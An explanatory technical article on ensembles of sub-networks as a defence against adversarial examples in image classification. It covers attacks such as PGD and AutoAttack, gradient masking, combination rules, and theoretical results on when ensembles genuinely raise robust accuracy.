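# Ensembles of sub-networks as a defence against adversarial examples: how they are built, how they are tested, and when the gain in robust accuracy is real

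## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and ensembles

An ensemble defence protects an image classifier from adversarial examples by replacing its single neural network with several, usually small, sub-networks (also called sub-models, members or base classifiers) and combining their outputs into one answer. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images by searching for the tiny change that most raises a network's prediction error. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. Researchers call this transferability, and an ensemble defence has to overcome it, because combining sub-networks doesn't help if a change that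 misleads one also misleads all the others.

For an image $x$, a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so an image with a negative margin is misclassified.

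### The attacker's limit and the attacker's knowledge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that is at most a small distance $\epsilon$ from the natural image $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong. The ensemble literature mostly measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A colour image stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, which papers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of $\epsilon$ = 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 brightness levels, and a limit of 0.01 allows about two and a half levels.

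Networks that have gone through adversarial training are usually tested at 8/255, and ensembles that have not are usually tested at 0.01. Robust accuracy at 0.01 cannot be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attacker's limit is less than a third as large. Even the order of two defences may change with the limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied $\epsilon$ for ten networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and every network moved by at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. Carlini and colleagues concede that the whole setting matches real attackers poorly, but argue that a classifier which fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

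Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence. A transfer attacker has no access to the target, so makes adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes they also fool the target. A query-only attacker sends images to the classifier and sees the scores or labels it returns. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker by default, following the rule in cryptography that a design should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. The defender may keep secret only the random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction, and the attacker still knows their distribution.

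Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the type of attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that made adversarial training standard, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network against white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. With ensembles, the term "transferability" can also mislead. Low transferability between the sub-networks is a design goal, but a white-box attacker has access to all the sub-networks and need not rely on transfer.

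### CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20

Nearly all the numbers come from CIFAR-10, a data set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 and test on the other 10,000, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 images. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for instance, one robust network classifies 9,006 of the 10,000 unaltered images correctly, so its robust accuracy can be at most 90.06%.

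Attacks are slow, so some papers run them on only 1,000 test images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 points on the full set of 10,000. A gain of a point or two on the smaller set is weak evidence of a real improvement.

The usual sub-network is ResNet-20, which has 20 layers and only about 270,000 weights. It is a residual network, a design that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2015, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its own input: $x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l, w_l)$, where $w_l$ is the block's weights. ResNet-18, another common choice, has fewer layers, but they are much wider and have some 11 million weights. Two ensembles of ResNets can therefore have sub-networks that differ fortyfold in size.

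### PGD, FGSM and adversarial training

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. The standard attack turns this around: it keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Under the ℓ∞ norm, one step of projected gradient descent (PGD) is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves each value up or down by the step size $\alpha$. The sign is enough because the limit applies to each value separately, so each can move by the full step. The projection $\Pi$ then clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the valid range. For example, with a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2, four upward steps take a pixel value from 100 to 108, and a fifth has no effect. PGD starts at a random point within the limit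 and repeats the step, often dozens or hundreds of times. IFGSM is the same procedure without the random start.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step form of PGD. It starts at the natural image and changes each value by the full limit: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that this works because neural networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model, thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way add up to a large one, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to change. With a limit of 0.1, much larger than those used today, an early convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM. PGD is stronger because it recomputes the gradient at each step, while FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting image staying accurate all the way to the limit.

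Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per data set and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks but badly for many others, for reasons explained below.

They also gave adversarial training the form it still has, a min-max problem:

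$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the trainer runs a few PGD steps on each batch and then updates the weights on the result. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so ten steps make training take roughly ten times as much computation. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training also needs a considerably larger network than ordinary classification does, which is a problem for ensembles built from networks as small as ResNet-20.

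Robust networks also tend to have lower natural accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 98 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists at 8/255. They average 87.49% natural and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% natural accuracy. Early interest in ensembles came partly from the hope of gaining some robustness without this loss.

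### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy at limit $\epsilon$ is the share of test images for which *no* permitted change causes a mistake. Evaluators cannot try every change, so they run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack shows that an image is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would cause a mistake. The measured figure may therefore overestimate robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

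Certified accuracy is the share of images for which someone has proved that no permitted change causes a mistake, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Attacks give an upper bound, and the two can be close. For one network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, verification puts robust accuracy at 93.32% or more, and Croce and Hein (2020) measured 93.96% under the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The true value therefore lies within a gap of 0.64 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the gap is usually far wider.

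The attacks in question are AutoAttack, a fixed set of four that Croce and Hein published because so many evaluations had depended on badly tuned PGD:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
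- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes $t$. With the logits sorted in decreasing order as $z_{\pi_1}, z_{\pi_2}, \dots$, the loss is $-(z_y - z_t)\,/\,\big(z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})\big)$. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves it unchanged.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into a given wrong class, again for nine classes.
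- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This rule matters because attacks of similar strength succeed on different images. One CIFAR-10 defence, k-Winners-Take-All, had a natural accuracy of 79.28% and a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. Its accuracy fell to 39.99% under APGD-CE alone, 32.34% under targeted APGD-DLR, and 20.44% under Square Attack, while FAB did not lower it. The model classified 18.50% of images correctly under all four attacks.

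Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 published models had lower robust accuracy than their original papers reported, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

RobustBench still ranks defences by AutoAttack, though the method is becoming dated. Scionis and colleagues point out that it gives no indication of how close it has come to the worst case. Their own attack sets matched or beat it on 10 of 13 held-out networks under ℓ∞, though by less than one point on their 100-point scale. All the networks they tested were adversarially trained, and AutoAttack is most reliable on such networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute keeps 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, and FAB and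 Square Attack break no inputs that the two APGD attacks had missed. Ensembles are harder to test. In 2022 Yu, Gao and Xu found in *MORA* that AutoAttack greatly overstated the robustness of several ensemble defences.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Most overstated robust accuracies come from gradient masking, where the network's gradients are useless to the attack although adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein give the example of a CIFAR-10 network with logits so large that the softmax probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but an attack with the targeted DLR loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing every logit by a constant also makes PGD effective again, without changing any of the network's decisions.

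Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference to this effect. They sort the causes into gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary with random numbers, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Their warning signs are useful to anyone reading a defence paper:

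- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without gradients does better than one with them;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD does not;
- a larger limit does not help the attacker, or an unlimited attack still fails on some images.

Square Attack's result on k-Winners-Take-All is a clear example of a gradient-free attack succeeding where gradient-based attacks are hindered, which is a sign of gradient masking. The defence uses an activation function whose output jumps when the input changes slightly, chosen to deny attackers a usable gradient.

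An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. When an ensemble decides by majority vote, a small change to the image usually changes no vote, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced each vote, for the attack only, with a steep softmax of the logits divided by 0.1. Averaging probabilities can cause a similar problem, because each sub-network's softmax can flatten the gradient before the outputs are averaged. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) therefore attacks the margin of the logits, without the softmax, and doubles the number of PGD steps until accuracy stops falling.

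An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they attacked, although the designers of almost all of them had already run adaptive evaluations. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, a limit that also applies to AutoAttack.

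For defences that use random numbers, the standard adaptive tool is expectation over transformation (EOT). If $f_r$ is the classifier under the random draw $r$, the attacker wants the gradient of its average behaviour and estimates it from $n$ draws:

$$\frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \nabla_x f_{r_2}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n} \;\approx\; \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big].$$

The estimate works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. For example, to attack a network that adds fresh noise to its layers at every prediction, the attacker averages the gradient over 20 draws of the noise before each PGD step. Croce and Hein used the same number for randomised defences. With a single draw, the noise would determine much of each step's direction.

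### Three ways to combine sub-networks

An ensemble is a set of $M$ sub-networks that acts as one classifier. Write $z^{(m)}(x)$ for the logits of sub-network $m$ and $p^{(m)}(x)$ for its softmax probabilities. The combination rule is one of the following:

$$\text{probability averaging:}\quad \hat y = \arg\max_k \tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m p^{(m)}_k(x)$$

$$\text{logit averaging:}\quad \hat y = \arg\max_k \tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_m z^{(m)}_k(x)$$

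$$\text{majority vote:}\quad \hat y = \arg\max_k \textstyle\sum_m \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_j z^{(m)}_j(x) = k\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The rules agree when the sub-networks are identical but can disagree completely otherwise, as in this made-up case with three sub-networks and three classes. Each cell gives the logit and, after the slash, the probability.

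| | cat | dog | frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-network 1 | 2.2 / 0.518 | 2.0 / 0.424 | 0.0 / 0.057 |
| Sub-network 2 | 2.2 / 0.549 | −4.0 / 0.001 | 2.0 / 0.450 |
| Sub-network 3 | −4.0 / 0.000 | 4.0 / 0.881 | 2.0 / 0.119 |
| Votes | **2** | 1 | 0 |
| Average probability | 0.356 | **0.435** | 0.209 |
| Average logit | 0.13 | 0.67 | **1.33** |

Voting gives cat, which wins narrowly in two sub-networks. Probability averaging gives dog, because it takes into account sub-network 3's high confidence, which voting ignores. Logit averaging gives frog, which no sub-network chose, because cat and dog each have one score of −4. Logits have no lower bound, so one sub-network can keep a class from winning. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one of three sub-networks can shift a class's average by at most a third.

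Researchers disagree about whether this sensitivity is good or bad. *E-SMAD* (2026) averages logits on the ground that this keeps information about how strongly each sub-network favours one class over another, which probabilities smooth over and votes discard. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, found a drawback when they summed the logits of three adversarially trained networks and attacked the sum. Two of the networks still classified about two thirds of the resulting images correctly, but the third's accuracy fell to 48.8%, and its logits pulled the total to the wrong class. The researchers then switched to majority vote, which also makes the ensemble harder to attack by gradient. Part of any improvement may therefore be gradient masking, and only an adaptive attack can distinguish that from a real gain in robustness.

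Sub-networks can learn separately or jointly. In separate training each one solves its own min-max problem, or its own ordinary training problem, and they meet only when the ensemble makes a prediction. Devvrit and colleagues worked this way, with networks that others had designed. In the plainest form of joint training there is one problem for all the weights together,

$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_E(x+\delta), y\big)\Big],$$

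where $f_E$ is the combined output, so that the attack during training targets the whole ensemble. There are mixtures. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes training images made by attacking the ensemble's averaged probabilities, on which each sub-network then updates its weights from its own loss with its own optimiser. Diversity training adds a further term or a further source of training images, so that an attack on one sub-network is less likely to fool the others.

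### How ensembles came into the field

Ensembles are much older than adversarial examples, and averaging several models is a standard way to gain a little natural accuracy. Once researchers knew that single networks were fragile, they soon tried ensembles as a defence. Devvrit and colleagues trace these early attempts, few of which lasted. Warren He and colleagues combined several weak defences and found that the combination was also weak. Another group tested ordinary ensemble techniques such as bagging, which trains each model on a different random sample of the data, but only against weak attacks. A third group added random noise inside a network and averaged its predictions over several draws, in effect making an ensemble from a single set of weights.

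The name "ensemble adversarial training", which dates from those years, still causes confusion. The method trains a single network on adversarial examples made on several other networks, so it is not an ensemble defence in the sense used above.

From 2019 on, researchers deliberately made sub-networks differ by using a special loss function, different numerical precisions or different output codes. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, including one of each kind.

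## Why combining sub-networks can raise robust accuracy

The attacks of 2020 broke particular ensembles but did not settle whether combining sub-networks should help in principle. The usual argument is that an attacker has to fool several networks with one change to the image, which should be harder than fooling one. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, accept this intuition but point out that it guarantees nothing. They cite an ensemble that Warren He and colleagues attacked successfully with changes as little as 6% larger than a single network required. For ensembles that average scores, a short inequality shows how much of this intuition is provable.

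### The margin inequality

Let $s_k^{(m)}(x')$ be the score that sub-network $m$ gives class $k$ on an altered image $x'$. The score may be a logit or a probability, as long as the ensemble averages the same quantity. The sub-network's margin is $\mu_m(x') = s_y^{(m)}(x') - \max_{k\neq y} s_k^{(m)}(x')$, and the ensemble's margin $\mu_E(x')$ is the same difference computed from the averaged scores. The worst-case margin is the lowest value an attacker can reach within the limit, and an image is robust when that value is positive. Then

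$$\min_{x'} \mu_E(x') \;\ge\; \min_{x'} \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x') \;\ge\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \min_{x'} \mu_m(x').$$

The left-hand step holds because the ensemble's margin is measured against the one wrong class with the highest averaged score, while each $\mu_m$ is measured against the strongest wrong class in its own sub-network. Suppose three sub-networks all give the correct class a logit of 2, and each gives 3 to a different wrong class and 0 to the rest. Every sub-network is wrong, with a margin of −1, but the average logits are 2 for the correct class and 1 for each of the three wrong ones, so the ensemble is right, with a margin of +1.

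The right-hand step holds because the attacker has to choose one $x'$ for all the sub-networks, whereas in the last expression the attacker may choose a different $x'$ for each. One shared change cannot do more damage on average than $M$ changes tailored to the individual sub-networks.

The ensemble's worst-case margin is at least the mean of the sub-networks' worst-case margins. If every sub-network withstands all permitted changes to an image, the ensemble does too. It also does if one sub-network fails but the others hold by enough to keep the mean positive, as with worst-case margins of −1 and +3. With majority voting, the ensemble withstands every permitted change if more than half of the sub-networks do.

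The inequality does not guarantee that the ensemble beats its best sub-network. Two sub-networks with worst-case margins of +2 and −4 have a mean of −1. If the same change and the same wrong class are worst for both, the ensemble's margin is −1, and it fails on an image that the better sub-network classifies correctly on its own. The ensemble can also do worse than its best sub-network over a whole test set. If two sub-networks are each robust on 50% of the images but both are robust on only 30%, the guarantee for the averaged ensemble covers those 30%, plus any images where one sub-network's positive margin outweighs the other's negative margin.

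Zhang and colleagues rescale each sub-network before combining them, because a sub-network with large logits can dominate a raw average whether or not it is the robust one.

### A linear example

The gap between the ensemble's worst-case margin and the mean depends on how far the sub-networks' weaknesses cancel. Linear models show this exactly. Take an image with two pixel values, two classes and a margin of 3 before the attack, and let the attacker change each value by up to $\epsilon = 1$. If the margin has gradient $g$, a change $\delta$ moves it to $3 + g\cdot\delta$. The attacker's best choice under ℓ∞ is to move every value by the full amount against the sign of its gradient, which gives a worst-case margin of

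$$3 - \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 = 3 - (|g_1| + |g_2|).$$

Averaging two such models averages their gradients. The table shows three pairs, in each of which both sub-networks fail on their own.

| Gradients of the two sub-networks | Cosine similarity | Worst-case margin of each alone | Averaged gradient | Worst-case margin of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (2, −2) | 0 | −1 | (2, 0) | **+1** |
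| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 0 | −1 | (2, 2) | **−1** |
| (2.5, 1.5) and (2.5, −1.5) | 0.47 | −1 | (2.5, 0) | **+0.5** |

The gradients in each of the top two pairs are orthogonal (their cosine similarity is zero), but only the ensemble with gradients (2, 2) and (2, −2) is robust. Its sub-networks respond in opposite ways to the second pixel, so their average does not depend on it. The sub-networks with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4) depend on different pixels, so an attacker who may change every pixel can attack both. The bottom pair has more similar gradients than the middle pair but gains more robustness, because part of its gradient cancels in the average.

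Much of the ensemble literature measures diversity by the cosine similarity between the sub-networks' loss gradients. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) argued in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* that misaligned gradients shrink the set of changes that fool several sub-networks at once. They tested this only against transfer attacks. In the linear case, with two gradients of equal length, cosine similarity determines how much averaging weakens an attack under the ℓ2 norm, which limits the total length of the change. The averaged gradient is $\sqrt{(1+\cos)/2}$ times as long as either one, or 0.71 times when they are orthogonal. Cosine similarity is not enough under ℓ∞, where the attacker's power depends on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Averaging reduces that sum only where the two gradients have opposite signs at the same pixel.

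Real networks are not linear, but Zhang and colleagues showed how cancellation carries over. For each network and image they compute a linear function $L_t\cdot\delta + c_t$ that lies below the margin against a given wrong class for every permitted $\delta$. With weights $\alpha_t$ on the sub-networks, these functions add up, and under ℓ∞ the ensemble's margin against that class is at least

$$-\epsilon\,\Big\|\sum_t \alpha_t L_t\Big\|_1 + \sum_t \alpha_t c_t .$$

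They choose the weights to make this bound large, because with few networks an equal average may not cancel much. In their plot of $L$ for a handwritten "1" from MNIST, an ordinary network's values were noisy across the background, while an adversarially trained network's values were sparse and lay on the digit. This noise should cancel well if it differs between networks. Adversarially trained sub-networks have less of it, so they should gain less from averaging.

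### Voting and the independence assumption

A second argument treats the sub-networks as a jury. If a change to an image fools each of five sub-networks with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the probability that it fools at least three is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.163.$$

Voting would therefore cut the attacker's success rate from 30% to about 16%, and more sub-networks would cut it further.

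Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved general versions of this. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that fit the same data almost equally well. Take an odd number $k$ of them and a rule that assigns each image a change, and suppose that the change fools each model with probability at most $p < \tfrac12$. If the failures are independent, the probability that the majority vote fails is at most

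$$e^{-k\,D(\frac12\|p)}, \qquad D(\tfrac12\|p) = -\ln\!\big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big).$$

The bound is loose for small ensembles. With $p = 0.3$ and five models, it is 65%, while the exact figure is 16%. But it shrinks exponentially with the number of models, to about 1% for 51.

For dependent failures, with a correlation of at most $\rho$ between any two models, they proved the bound

$$\frac{v}{v+(\frac12-p)^2}, \qquad v = p(1-p)\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

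Here $v$ is the largest variance that the share of fooled models can have. As $k$ grows, the bound approaches a floor above zero. With $p = 0.3$, the floor is 34% for $\rho = 0.1$ and 51% for $\rho = 0.2$, both above the 30% failure rate of a single model. The real failure rate may be lower than these upper bounds, but they no longer prove that voting helps.

Sub-networks' failures are correlated even if nobody attacks the ensemble as a whole, because some images are harder than others. Suppose an attack fools each of five sub-networks with probability 0.55 on the hard half of the images and 0.05 on the easy half, independently once the image is fixed. Each sub-network then fails on 30% of images overall. A majority vote fails on 59% of the hard images and 0.1% of the easy ones, or 29.7% overall, so voting gains almost nothing. Adding sub-networks raises the failure rate, because the majority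 in a large ensemble will nearly always be wrong on the hard half.

The argument is weaker still when an attacker optimises against the whole ensemble. The theorems concern one given change per image, but robustness requires that no permitted change fools the ensemble. If an attacker could try 20 unrelated changes, each with a 16% chance of fooling the majority, at least one would work 97% of the time, compared with 99.9% against a single sub-network with a 30% failure rate. In practice an attacker does better than random trials by following the gradient. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out that measures of ensemble diversity come from work on unaltered data, and that assumptions such as independent, identically distributed inputs fail when an adversary picks the inputs.

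Two sub-networks can have zero transferability between them and still share an adversarial example, as the linear pair with gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4) shows. The best attack on one sub-network lowers that sub-network's margin to −1 but leaves the other's at 3, so it does not transfer, and the average margin is still +1. The joint attack lowers both pixels, which brings both margins to −1 and fools the ensemble.

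Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may target several models at once, but argue that this takes a lot of computation and that there may be no single change that fools many diverse models. The computation argument is reasonable for the sparse decision trees used in most of their experiments, which have no gradients to follow. It is weak for neural networks, because an averaged ensemble is one differentiable function and computing its gradient takes only one backward pass per sub-network. For neural networks, the main question is therefore whether a shared adversarial example exists.

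Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a direct test of independence. They divide the share of images on which an attack makes all the sub-networks give the same wrong answer by the product of its success rates against each sub-network alone. If adversarial examples were scattered at random, the ratio would be near 1. For example, if an attack fools each of three sub-networks on 40% of images, we would expect it to fool all three on 6.4% if their failures were independent. If it makes all three give the same wrong answer on 32%, the ratio is 5. The ratio depends on the attack, so it is of little use to a defender unless the attack targets the whole ensemble.

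They also stated the ideal that no change to the image should lower every sub-network's confidence in the correct class at once. This is very demanding for networks that behave linearly near the image. By Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, it holds only if some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights, is exactly zero. Two sub-networks would need gradients pointing in opposite directions, but Adam and Speciel note that independently trained networks have roughly orthogonal gradients. With three such networks, about one direction in eight lowers all three confidences. A random change would usually miss these directions, but an attacker who knows the gradients can find one by stepping against their sum.

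In their experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, ensembles of three networks with a smaller share of such directions tended to resist attacks better. PGD, which they ran on only 500 images, often succeeded at larger perturbation limits regardless of the gradient training. They also warn that three copies of one adversarially trained network have the worst possible score for gradient diversity, yet may well be more robust than three diverse, ordinarily trained networks.

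### What gradient similarity and smoothness guarantee

Gradients at the original image describe only its immediate surroundings, so any theorem about larger changes must also limit how fast the gradients turn. *TRS* (2021) contains a pair of theorems of this kind about two networks, $F$ and $G$, under the ℓ2 norm. They concern a targeted attack, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class $t$. Transfer means that both networks classify the natural image correctly and both assign the altered one to $t$. A network is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient never changes by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance. The upper bound on transfer is

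$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\bar S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on natural images, $B$ is the maximum length of any loss gradient, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss of either network for class $t$ on any natural image. $\bar S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two loss gradients over all images and labels. The square root is the ℓ2 factor from the linear example, and it equals the highest cosine similarity that one step can have with both gradients at once.

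Suppose, for illustration, that $\xi_F + \xi_G = 0.4$, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and $\epsilon B = 2$. With $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.1$, the bound is 44% for identical gradients and 27% for orthogonal ones. With $\beta\epsilon^2 = 1$, the bound is 68% for orthogonal gradients, and there is no bound for identical ones because the denominator is zero. Less smooth networks with orthogonal gradients can therefore have a worse bound than smoother networks with identical gradients.

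The lower bound has the form $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients, and $C$ and $k$ depend on the attack's success against $F$, the networks' error rates, the perturbation limit and the networks' smoothness. When two accurate, smooth networks have closely aligned gradients everywhere, a strong attack on one must often work on the other.

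The upper bound holds however the attacker found the change, so it covers joint attacks as well as transfer attacks. Its assumptions are restrictive, though:

- The limit must be small enough to keep the denominator positive.
- $\bar S$ is a maximum over all inputs, so a single place where the gradients align can spoil it.
- Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, u)$, whose slope jumps at zero. Their gradients jump too, and strictly speaking no finite $\beta$ exists.
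- The theorem bounds the chance that *both* networks choose class $t$. An averaged ensemble can fail when only one sub-network is wrong, if it is confident enough.

The experiments in *TRS* support the claim that orthogonal gradients are not enough. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only to make its gradients orthogonal at the training images kept 56.1% accuracy under one-step FGSM at a limit of 0.02, but 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.01. Adding a penalty on the length of each gradient at the training image raised accuracy under the same PGD attack to 15.7%. Penalising the longest gradients found anywhere near the image raised it to 50.5%, though it fell to 15.1% when the limit doubled to 0.02. Orthogonality alone may fail because gradients that are orthogonal at an image can line up a short distance away, so that the decision boundaries lie close together. But shorter gradients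 also make each sub-network harder to fool on its own, as the formula $3 - \epsilon\|g\|_1$ shows, so the gain from 0.0% to 50.5% cannot all be credited to reduced transfer.

### Two networks against one

Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, studied when an ensemble of two networks has a lower error than one network of the same kind. Their theorem concerns ambiguous pairs, which are two examples from different classes that lie very close together. Adversarial training makes a network's loss flatter, so its scores cannot change much between the two examples. If it classifies one correctly and confidently, it will wrongly give the other the same label.

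Their toy example has a single numerical input and two classes. The first network gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 at the input 0.3 and 0.36 at 0.7, so it gets only the first right. The second network gives it 0.37 and 0.89, so it gets only the second right. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gives 0.635 and 0.625, so the ensemble gets both right. This works because each network is more confident where it is right than where it is wrong.

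The proof adds up such cases. Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly drawn network classifies a given example of the pair correctly. It never classifies both correctly, so its expected error on the pair is $1-q$. Two independently drawn networks get different examples right with probability $2q^2$, and the ensemble then makes no error. With probability $2q^2$ they get the same example right, and the ensemble makes one error in two. Counting everything else as a complete failure, the ensemble's expected error is at most

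$$\tfrac12\cdot 2q^2 + (1-4q^2) = 1-3q^2,$$

which is below $1-q$ whenever $q > \tfrac13$. At $q = 0.4$, for example, the error falls from 60% to at most 52%. Deng and Mu write the condition as $p > 0.425$, where $q = p - \tfrac12 p^2$. They describe $p$ as the probability of classifying an example correctly. That cannot be quite right, because their calculation treats the two successes as independent after showing that they exclude each other. The conclusion survives, with $q$ in place of $p$.

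The theorem requires several other things:

- Both networks are multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, with bounded loss curvature and bounds on a matrix built from their weights and activation slopes.
- A correct answer comes with a score of at least $0.5 + 1/J$, and the mistake on its neighbour with a score of at most that, where $J > 2$ is a constant that also sets how close a pair must be.
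- The scores of the remaining classes are small.
- The ensemble averages the two outputs or takes the larger score for each class.

Deng and Mu note that their result is limited to two perceptrons. For a defender, a greater limitation is that the examples are fixed. The ambiguous pairs represent the difficulty that adversarial training creates, but no attacker chooses an input after seeing the two networks. Assuming that the two draws are independent is reasonable for fixed examples, but a joint attack undermines that assumption.

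### Four possible sources of a reported gain

When a paper reports that an ensemble is more robust than one of its sub-networks, the difference can come from cancelling gradients, lower variance, more parameters or gradient masking.

Gradient cancellation is the benefit specific to ensembles, and a joint attacker cannot avoid it, at least where the networks are close to linear. A defender can check for it on test images by dividing the ℓ1 norm of the ensemble's margin gradient by the mean ℓ1 norm of the sub-networks' margin gradients, all taken against the same wrong class. In the linear example, this ratio is 0.5 for the pair that gains most and 1 for the pair that gains nothing. The comparison should use the logit margin, because a saturated softmax shrinks the loss gradient without changing any decision.

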